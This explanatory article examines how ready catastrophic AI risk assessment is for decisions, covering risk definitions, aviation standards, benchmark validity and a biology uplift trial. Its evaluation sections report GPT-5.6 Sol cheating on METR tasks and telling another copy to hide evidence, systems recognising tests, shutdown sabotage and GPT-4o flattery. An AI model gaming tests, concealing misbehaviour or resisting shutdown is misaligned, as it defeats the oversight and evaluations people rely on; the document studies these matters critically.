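# Is the science of catastrophic AI risk ready for decisions, and what do structured risk assessments add?

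## What a decision needs from a risk estimate

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will contribute to harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Most of the discussion concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. People might use such a system to make a weapon or attack computer networks. A system might also do damage while unsupervised, or escape the control of the people who run it. The companies that build these systems and the governments that oversee them have to judge how safe each one is and decide whether to train, release or restrict it. Their methods for estimating the danger are new, and include tests of what a system can do, experiments on how much it helps people do harm, numerical models, surveys of experts, and formal arguments that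 a system is safe.

Other industries have long had settled routines for managing risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides the work into five stages: setting the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk, identifying what could go wrong, analysing how likely and how serious it is, evaluating the result against the criteria, and reducing the risk. The analysis produces an estimate, which somebody has to act on in the evaluation. The paper finds that scientists have reached no stable consensus for frontier AI, partly because the technology changes so fast, and that emerging safety practices often depart from the established routines.

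### What counts as a catastrophe

California has put figures on the word. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and obliges large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier AI system will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to property losses above one billion dollars. The harm must come from a single incident in which the system did one of three things:

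- gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude more than you would expect from the headline figures. A thousand separate thefts of three million dollars each would total three billion dollars, but none would count as a catastrophe under the act. A two-billion-dollar cyberattack also seems to fall outside the definition if a hacker closely directs the AI system involved, since the clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The act also excludes the risk from information that people could get in much the same form from public sources other than AI.

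Where to draw such a line is a political choice, and the legislators moved it. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. By September 2025, the Assembly was considering a bill with the figure of 50. Neither version set a numerical probability, so developers have only the words "foreseeable" and "material" to judge how probable a catastrophe must be before it counts.

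### Risk, hazard and harm

The missing number matters because of what risk analysts mean by risk. The definition that most of them start from is that of Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, two consultants who worked on nuclear safety. To ask about the risk of a course of action, they argued, is to ask what can go wrong, how likely that is, and how bad the consequences would be. Each answer to the question of what can go wrong is a scenario, a described chain of events that leads to damage. If sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do, the risk R is the complete list:

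R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Paté-Cornell (2025), an engineer who specialises in risk analysis, writes that a quantitative analyst computes the probability and consequences of each scenario, while a qualitative one generally describes a risk with adjectives, calling it "small" or bigger than another risk. The Californian definition mixes the two approaches, using figures for the damage and adjectives for the likelihood.

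A hazard is a source of possible damage, and harm is the damage that actually occurs. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard to a rowboat and a liner, but crossing it in the rowboat is a much greater risk. In their notation, a hazard is the list above without the probabilities. Standards bodies define risk in different ways, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. The general management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects. The safety guide ISO/IEC 51 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is the more useful definition for catastrophes.

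People often shorten risk to "probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick call misleading. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths both come to one expected death, but an emergency planner would prepare for them differently. Kaplan and Garrick keep the whole list of scenarios, with their probabilities and consequences, and draw it as a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of damage at least that bad. An official worried about catastrophes needs the high-damage end of that curve, which an average can hide.

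No list of scenarios is ever complete. Critics made this complaint about a large American study of reactor accidents, and Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding one more line to the table, "other", and giving it a probability too. The fact that nothing of the kind has happened yet is evidence about that probability, and its strength depends on the length of the record. If a kind of event occurs at a constant average rate of φ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). Ten years without an event would be almost impossible if the true rate were one a year (about 0.005%), but would happen 37% of the time at one a decade and 90% of the time at one a century. So a decade without a disaster nearly rules out yearly disasters but is very weak evidence against a rate of one a century. Kaplan and Garrick fill gaps in the history of one power plant with the history of similar plants, but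 this year's AI system may resemble last year's only loosely, so the useful record for AI is shorter than the calendar suggests.

### Chance and ignorance

A gambler who knows a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, because of chance variation. If the coin is bent and nobody has tossed it, the gambler also doesn't know how often it will land heads in the long run. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. A few hundred tosses would remove most of it, but the next toss would still be a matter of chance.

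Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for how often something happens over repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. When analysts do not know how often a scenario would occur, they should replace its single probability with a probability distribution over the possible frequencies, written pᵢ(φᵢ). The risk curve then becomes a family of curves, and analysts can say, for example, "we are 90% confident that damage this bad happens less than once in a thousand years".

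The width of an estimate's uncertainty range can matter as much to a decision-maker as its middle. Suppose two estimates both centre on one chance in a thousand per year, but one could be off by a factor of two and the other by a factor of a hundred. With the second, it may be worth paying for more research before acting, or keeping a larger safety margin. Estimates of AI risk tend to have wide ranges. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, attribute most of the uncertainty to missing knowledge: the historical record is short, outside researchers lack access to the systems, and developers build a system by fitting billions of numbers to data, so they have no blueprint for working out how it will behave. They expect this to last as long as developers build AI in the current way.

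If probability measures knowledge, then risk depends on who is estimating it. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a Los Angeles man who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox, and so would have called reaching inside perfectly safe. Similarly, a developer with full test results and a regulator with a summary of them can reach different estimates without either making a mistake. Kaplan and Garrick add that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same estimate. Many statisticians would disagree, since people can begin from different assumptions, but the estimate still depends on the evidence, which is a good reason to ask for both.

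### Why a capability is a source of risk

Suppose a reliable test shows that a new AI system finds and exploits software flaws as well as an expert does. That capability is a hazard. To estimate the risk, an analyst needs the four quantities that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses for cyberattacks: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how often an attempt succeeds, and how much damage a success does. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does three million dollars of damage, for a total of 30 million dollars a year. If the AI system doubles the success rate, the annual damage rises to 60 million.

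If the developer restricts the system to vetted security firms, most of the extra 30 million disappears, but the test score stays the same. The score also stays the same if the criminals are held back by the difficulty of laundering the money, in which case they can break into more companies than before and still collect little more. Touzet and colleagues make this point when they call capabilities "sources of risks, not risks themselves".

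Murray and colleagues complain that the safety policies of frontier AI companies set limits on capabilities but not on risk. They would like analysts to be able to claim, for example, that if a system scores above a certain level on a test, we can be 90% certain that expected annual damage will exceed a billion dollars. Such a claim includes a measure of harm, a time period and a degree of confidence, so a decision-maker can compare it with a limit. It would still not settle whether a catastrophe under California's definition was likely, because many smaller incidents could add up to a billion dollars a year.

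### What a mature standard looks like

Civil aviation is the usual example of controlling risk with numbers, but the binding American regulation for large aircraft sets its standard in words. A catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single failure. The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which people often quote as the rule, comes from guidance. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how manufacturers can show compliance. The limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and the agency states that it is not a target for the accident rate.

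British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s derived this limit from rough estimates. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a ceiling of one per ten million hours for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the ceiling equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each.

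Nobody can directly test for a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to 114,155 aircraft years of flying day and night. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts, using fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a disaster back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose a function has two independent channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance of losing both in the same hour is one in ten billion, well within the one-in-a-billion guideline. If both channels depend on a power supply that fails once in a million hours, that chance rises to about one in a million, a thousand times too high. The FAA would reject that design in any case, because it treats failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as one failure. Manufacturers therefore study heat, leaks,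 fires, wiring and maintenance mistakes that could disable two channels at once. They also provide evidence from ground, flight and simulator tests and from the service history of similar equipment.

Even then, a calculated probability of one in a billion does not satisfy the FAA if experience indicates that the failure can happen. When a system is new and data are scarce, the agency asks for extra margin in the analysis or design, which the manufacturer may be able to relax after experience in service. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft built under the numerical rules and design principles together have had an acceptable record, and that record is a stronger reason to trust the standard than the original arithmetic.

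The FAA also leaves some risks unquantified. It considers numerical estimates of flight crew errors infeasible. It exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability requirement because emergencies vary too much to calculate the odds, and asks for particular design features or reliability tests instead. Its definition of external events excludes sabotage. Catastrophic AI scenarios often involve deliberate attacks, human mistakes and open-ended circumstances, so an aviation-style risk figure for AI would have to include kinds of risk that aviation regulators have not quantified.

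### The decisions and five tests of readiness

Many decisions that companies and governments make about AI don't require an absolute estimate of risk. Some only require comparing safeguards, such as whether a given budget would do more good spent on filtering dangerous answers or on preventing theft of the system. Engineers have long compared designs by "relative risk" when they had little faith in the separate estimates, and an error that inflates both estimates equally doesn't change the ranking. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to put the two sets of risk curves, with their uncertainty, side by side, since errors are not always equal. Other decisions trigger stronger safeguards when a warning sign appears. The sign has to appear before the danger does, and decision-makers have to know roughly how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a missed danger.

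Declaring a system safe requires more, because the claim covers every serious scenario, including the unlisted ones on the "other" line. Setting an absolute limit on risk requires the most, because every developer subject to the limit must estimate likelihood and severity in common units, with ranges that reflect the uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick doubted that such limits make sense. They argued that a risk is acceptable only in return for benefits and in comparison with the alternatives, which have unlisted scenarios of their own. Aviation regulators avoided this problem by starting from an existing accident rate, but there is no comparable rate for AI catastrophes.

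Five tests help judge whether a method is ready for decisions like these. They were written for this reference and have no official standing.

1. **The measurement is valid.** A test should measure the thing it is said to measure, a property known as construct validity. A written virology exam measures knowledge of virology, and a high score may say little about whether a system can talk a beginner through laboratory work.
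2. **It holds outside the laboratory.** This is external validity. Touzet and colleagues warn that watching an AI system in the lab is unlikely to give certainty about how it will behave elsewhere or with real users.
3. **Its link to harm is estimated.** Somebody has put estimates on the steps between the capability and the damage, and has compared the result with the baseline, the level of risk that would exist without the AI system.
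4. **Its uncertainty is stated.** The estimate comes with a range, and with some account of how much of that range is ignorance that further work could reduce.
5. **Outsiders can check it against outcomes.** Checking estimates against what happens is called validation. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on harm traceable to AI are too scarce for much of it so far, with a partial exception for biological weapons, where the absence of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound.

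An absolute limit needs all five. A company choosing between two safeguards can often manage with a valid measurement and a link to harm that is right about direction, even if the size of the effect is a guess. A trigger needs less than an absolute limit but more than a choice between safeguards, because a company can set it early to allow for a weak estimate if it accepts the false alarms.

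## What tests of AI systems measure, and what they miss

Suppose a company wants to show that its new AI system cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that claim directly, so the company runs a capability evaluation. It picks tasks that stand in for the dangerous work, tries to get the system's best performance on them, scores the results, and decides what the score means for the claim. An error at any step carries through to the conclusion.

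If a system completes a dangerous task by legitimate means, it can do that task. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the test task may have been a poor stand-in for the real one, the testers may have prompted the system badly, or the system may have performed below its ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 people from 13 countries worked on, concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. The previous edition, *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), uses the same sentence.

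### Choosing the tasks

Most capability evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring. They are easy to repeat and make systems easy to compare. But the tasks are only a proxy for the dangerous ability, and a benchmark that uses a poor proxy lacks construct validity. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests whether a system can work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory protocol. That is closer to real laboratory work than a quiz about viruses, though the system does not examine a contaminated sample or observe a beginner's shaky technique.

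Outsiders often can't judge how good a proxy a test is. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results for a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" but no sample question. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that readers therefore can't tell whether the questions test factual recall or planning, or whether the answers must be broad summaries or precise technical instructions. These differences matter a great deal when judging weapons risk.

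Most benchmarks also cover only the dangers that their designers thought of. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 of them (81%) test only for failures that researchers had already defined, such as replies to a fixed list of harmful requests. Another 33 search for new versions of known problems, and just two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. This means there is almost no testing for the "other" line in Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios, which stands for those nobody has identified. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

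Even a benchmark with well-chosen tasks becomes saturated, meaning it can no longer show improvement, once every new system scores close to the highest mark it allows. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new system o3 and its older system o1 had both scored 59% on an early version of the virology test, in a multiple-choice format with one correct option per question. SecureBio later tested both systems in the format it recommends, in which the system has to pick out every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI couldn't have followed that recommendation, since SecureBio published it afterwards, and the two versions of the test had slightly different questions. Still, a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that troubleshooting skill in virology had stopped improving, which was probably wrong.

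A benchmark can also stop being useful for safety before it saturates. Companies like to compare a system with human experts, because a score below the experts' is a natural reason to rule a danger out. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini systems. When Reed and colleagues added the human scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder format of the virology test, so that comparison favours Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company whose system scores as well as the experts needs either a harder test or a different argument to rule the danger out.

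### Drawing out the best performance

Testers try to draw out a system's full ability, which they call elicitation, by rewording the instructions, giving the system tools, letting it try several times, or training it further on similar tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, illustrates the effect with an invented system. The system averages 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with extra supporting software, and 63.7% with that software, more time, more room to answer and the best of five attempts. The invented human experts average 62%, so the system scores well below them or slightly above them depending on how much elicitation the testers do. The best-of-five score could overstate how much the system would help a beginner, who might not be able to tell which answer was best.

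Testers also have to decide whether to test a system with its safeguards in place. A system that refuses to discuss pathogens gets a low score even if it knows a lot about them, and anyone who gets around the refusal can obtain that knowledge. Some company reports publish only scores from systems with safeguards in place, which McCaslin and colleagues list as a known fault. Some researchers avoid the problem by testing "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse.

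The worst behaviour testers find in an AI system is only a lower bound on the worst it could do. Suppose a system fails at a dangerous task in all of 100 independent attempts. If its true success rate were 3%, it would still fail all 100 about 5% of the time, so the testers can be only roughly 95% confident that the rate is below 3%. At a rate close to 3%, a thousand attempts by determined users could produce about 30 successes on average. Users could also succeed more often by trying methods the testers didn't think of. In one large public competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.

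Ordinary use can also reveal problems that testers miss. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed in April 2025 to identify excessive flattery in its GPT-4o system, which then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. The Consensus concludes that no established method can give high confidence about a system's worst-case behaviour.

### Scoring, and the case of GPT-5.6 Sol

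In June 2026, one scoring rule changed a result more than twentyfold when METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

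GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public system that METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the system's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed what the secret tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count these attempts.

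| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each rule depends on a different assumption about what the system could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure treats the system as unable to do the task, when it may have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success credits the system with long stretches of software work that it never did, although finding and exploiting a weakness in the test is also a worrying skill. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a strong system. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human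 work.

The system's rank also depends on this choice. At 11.3 hours, it is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, it would be far ahead of both. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also says the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a system cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

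METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. After its own measurement failed, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so an outside evaluator was depending partly on the developer's numbers. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the published account. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions for them, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

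### From a score to a conclusion

Even when the tasks, elicitation and scoring are all sound, the company still has to say what follows from a result such as a 95% refusal rate. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of their 210 benchmarks rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, which count a rude reply and a usable weapon recipe as the same kind of failure. Only 36 grade failures by severity, and 14 of those have a principled basis for their grades.

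They also object to calling these rates probabilities. A benchmark rate describes how a system responds to the benchmark's questions, and real users ask a different mix. They propose a correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

A system that refuses 95% of each of two kinds of harmful request may still answer one kind a hundred times as often as the other. If the first kind makes up one in 100 real requests and the second makes up one in 10,000, the system will give about 500 harmful answers of the first kind and five of the second per million requests. Weighting test scores by how common each kind of request is works better for everyday harms than for catastrophes, because a person planning an attack is unlike the average user and will rephrase the request after a refusal.

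Tests can also overstate what AI systems do reliably. Researchers consistently find that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are less reliable in real work than their benchmark scores suggest. The same benchmark can also understate the most dangerous thing a system can occasionally do. For catastrophic risk, understating is usually worse, because an attacker may need only one success.

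Real-world data is hard to use in place of laboratory tests, as self-driving cars show. California has required companies that test such cars on public roads to report their mileage and each "disengagement", which is roughly an occasion when the automated driving stops and a human takes over. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, explain why nobody should use these reports to rank the companies. The companies choose different routes, vehicles and conditions, so a low disengagement rate may only reflect easy roads. National crash reports lack the mileage needed to turn a count into a rate, and serious crashes are so rare that showing a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles. Lin and colleagues suggest that analysts state the claim and every assumption behind it before interpreting such data. Real-world data on general-purpose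 AI systems is even harder to interpret, because there is no obvious equivalent of a mile for measuring their use.

Several developers have stopped concluding that their systems are below a "high" level of danger in biology or cybersecurity, because their evaluations no longer rule out that level. This reflects the limits of the tests and doesn't establish that the systems are that dangerous. Evidence that they are has to come from studies that test something closer to the actual harm, such as simulated network attacks and uplift trials with human participants.

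### Tendencies, and systems that notice the test

A capability is what a system can do when someone gets the best out of it. A tendency, or propensity, is what it does when nobody is steering it towards a particular result. When a user wants help with a weapon, capability matters most because the user supplies the intention. Tendencies also matter when the concern is that a system will deceive its developers or work around their restrictions.

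Tendencies are harder to test than capabilities. One genuine success shows that a system has a capability, but a tendency is a rate that depends on the situation. To measure a tendency to lie, for example, testers would need to know how often the system lies in the situations it will meet after release, and they can create only some of those. They also can't train the system to try harder, as they can when testing a capability, because the training would change the tendency they want to measure.

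The most serious obstacle is evaluation awareness, which means that a system recognises it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during a training run. By 2026, Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, had evaluated Claude 4.6 and found that it often wrote that it believed it was being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of whether the system was aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

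An AI system that notices it is being tested might behave differently or carry on as usual, and testers can't easily tell which. They can count the cases in which a system writes down its suspicion, but it might recognise a test without writing anything. The available remedies are to remove the cues that give a test away, watch for suspicious behaviour during testing, and build tests that are harder to game. It isn't clear how reliably future systems will be able to recognise a well-made test.

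METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how confusing the evidence can be. Besides the cheating, OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the system had concealed its own misbehaviour, including attempts to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because the misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had caught and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR credited OpenAI for avoiding training the system on its written reasoning, which could teach it to hide its intentions, for monitoring its own staff's use of the system, and for sharing incidents with METR.

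If a future system misbehaves much less often in tests, it may be better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR says that such a result could increase its concern. Evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell the two apart, and a test shortly before release does not give them that access.

### How strong the evidence for misalignment has to be

Over the past few years, researchers have published many studies of AI systems that seem to scheme, deceive, flatter or resist shutdown. In June 2026, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argued in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that the conclusions of many of these studies go beyond their evidence, and they ran several checks of their own.

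In "emergent misalignment", training a system on a narrow set of bad examples appears to make it misbehave more widely. Researchers usually measure this by asking a second AI system to judge the first one's answers. Gupta and colleagues took a fixed set of answers and changed only which system judged them and whether an answer exactly on the cut-off score counted. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. In another experiment, they trained a small system on harmless but odd material. The judge still labelled 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. A 6% rate after training on harmful examples may therefore be only weak evidence of emergent misalignment.

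An audit of DeceptionBench, a test of deception whose makers claimed that its labels agreed with human judgement 97.1% of the time, found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts a judge would need to decide whether the system had deceived anyone. Detectors that look for deception inside a system often wrongly flagged sarcasm or an actor rehearsing a dishonest line. In a well-known study of shutdown, some systems sabotaged the mechanism that would turn them off, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers later traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the systems' incentive to finish the task.

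Gupta and colleagues want each study to declare which of three kinds of claim it is making:

- **Behavioural:** in a stated setting, with a stated judge, the system does a certain thing at a certain rate.
- **Functional:** in a realistic setting, the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect, such as misleading people, and the effect survives changes of wording and user.
- **Causal:** a particular factor, inside or outside the system, produces the behaviour. The researchers have changed that factor, seen the behaviour change as predicted, and tested the rival explanations.

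The three claims support different decisions. Behavioural evidence is enough to justify monitoring, further study or public disclosure. Functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting or regulating a system. A safety case that has to stay valid in new conditions needs causal evidence. Researchers don't have to establish the three in order, and could prove a narrow mechanism without showing any harm.

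Other researchers defend less rigorous work because exploratory studies generate hypotheses. They argue that a vivid demonstration shows researchers where to look, and that requiring full controls at that stage might stop anyone from looking. Gupta and colleagues accept this and ask only that such work be labeled exploratory. That seems a fair compromise among researchers, since it adds only a sentence to the introduction, but it may be less useful to a minister who hears that a system "resisted shutdown" and never reads the introduction.

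A tougher objection, based on precaution, is that waiting for good evidence is a bad policy when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation for years. Gupta and colleagues reply that weak evidence can justify action as long as nobody describes it as strong, and that the right standard depends on the relative harm of the two errors. This answers the objection in principle, but somebody still has to estimate those harms, and the misalignment studies don't. Separating the three kinds of claim also doesn't solve the problem of evaluation awareness. A behavioural claim holds only for its stated setting, and if the system recognises that setting as a test, the measured rate may not indicate how it behaves anywhere else.

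Some studies already meet the highest of these standards. In 2024, for example, researchers found a pattern of internal activity that controlled refusals in several openly available systems. When they removed it, the refusals disappeared while general ability stayed about the same. The proposal to label every claim is too recent to have changed common practice.

### Proposed repairs

In a 2025 section on metrology, the science of measurement, Tegmark and colleagues found that tests of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. In a mature field, two laboratories that measure the same thing get the same answer within a known error. The spread from 3.7% to 12.9% on identical answers shows how far AI testing is from that. Better measurement would let developers and regulators use smaller safety margins, because they would know how large their errors were.

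The 2026 edition no longer has a separate section on metrology. It makes the more modest recommendation that evaluation reports record the system version, the environment, the tasks, the elicitation procedure, the success criteria, and the assumptions that connect the system's behaviour to a risk. The 2025 edition described the science of measuring capabilities and tendencies as "nascent", and the 2026 edition described it as "not fully mature". Both editions set research priorities but are not binding, so metrology for AI is on the agenda but not yet routine.

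In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) asks what justifies assigning a number to a capability, and calls current practice a "wild-west of largely incommensurable practices". Numbers can represent length because they match how rods behave. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third, and two rods laid end to end have the sum of their lengths. Nobody has shown that AI capability behaves like this. One system may beat another at virology and lose to it at programming, in which case no single ranking describes them. Even on one test, a score of 60% need not reflect twice the ability of a score of 30%.

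This matters for calculating risk because reliability engineering adds and multiplies quantities, and only some scales permit those operations. Perrier proposes combining the mathematical theory of scales with metrology (the science of measurement) and psychometrics, the branch of psychology that infers hidden traits such as intelligence from answers to test questions. Perrier would measure physical properties, such as the computing power a system uses, in physical units, and would measure scheming or deception with methods closer to psychology. The proposal is still a research programme, since Perrier calls the paper a sketch and leaves the formal work to other publications.

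STREAM, the standard from McCaslin and colleagues, is the most practical of the three proposals. It is a checklist for model reports, in which companies publish safety test results when they release a system. The first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities. Its items include a sample question, the number of test runs, the margin of error, details of the elicitation and a human comparison. If a detail would help someone build a weapon, the company can show it to an independent body, which vouches for it in the report.

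In its most demanding items, STREAM asks companies to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which findings would show their conclusion to be false, and whether they set those conditions before running the test. Suppose a company announces in advance that it will stop claiming a system can't troubleshoot virology experiments if the system scores above the expert average. If the system does, the company has to drop the claim or explain publicly why the result was misleading. Without the announcement, the company could decide after seeing the score that the expert average didn't matter.

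Reed and colleagues, who also helped to write STREAM, assessed the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against it and invited the companies to dispute their judgements. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven, which included a sample question, full details of the elicitation, and the conditions that would falsify the conclusion. Individual tests were documented less well than these totals suggest. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met, at least in part, five of the 19 criteria that applied to it. The three reports were among the most detailed available, so typical reporting was probably poorer. All three came out before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether companies have adopted it, but it does provide a baseline for measuring adoption.

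McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM grades the reporting, not the tests, so a company could satisfy every item while describing a bad test. Fixing a rule in advance has a similar limit. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it already had a standard rule of counting cheating as failure. The rule kept METR from picking whichever of its three figures it liked best, but METR still didn't trust the resulting figure of 11.3 hours.

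## From test results to harm in the world: baselines and uplift

An analyst cannot estimate harm from a test score alone, even one that everybody trusts. The analyst also has to find out who would attempt the harmful act and how often, what those people could do without the AI system (the baseline), how much the system would add to their ability (the uplift), and how defenders would respond.

In the invented case of the 100 criminal groups, an AI system that doubled their success rate from 2% to 4% raised the annual damage from 30 million dollars to 60 million. That assumes nobody else changes their behaviour. If the system also makes the work easy enough for 50 new groups to start, the damage rises to 90 million. If the victims then fix their software faster and bring the success rate down to 3%, the damage falls to 67.5 million.

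Cybersecurity analysts already have methods for this kind of estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed one, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which splits the risk into how often attacks occur, how vulnerable the target is, and how large the loss would be. The method's designers were thinking of human attackers with fairly stable habits. It doesn't allow for AI systems that attack on their own, or for abilities that change within months, so past attack rates are a weaker guide than they used to be.

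### A laboratory trial with beginners

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give one group of people an AI system, withhold it from another, and compare what they achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Earlier studies had mostly tested written plans, and the few with laboratory work were very small or short.

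Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. All could use the internet, but 77 were randomly assigned to also have access to the leading AI systems of the time, with the filters for dangerous biological requests switched off. The other 76 could not use AI. The systems included o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series, so some participants had help from systems that matched or beat experts on written tests.

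The participants worked alone and received goals but no instructions. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

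The other results lean slightly towards the AI group. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The AI group also succeeded at this about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, but not to finish.

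Participants' accounts help explain why. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system, perhaps because videos of laboratory work teach things that text can't. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have. The AI systems gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analysing DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas the experts who write benchmark questions can do both.

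### What a null result can show

On this trial's main outcome, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.24 to 2.62, is too wide to conclude that AI gives no uplift. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the rate with AI could have been as low as about 1.6% or as high as about 17%.

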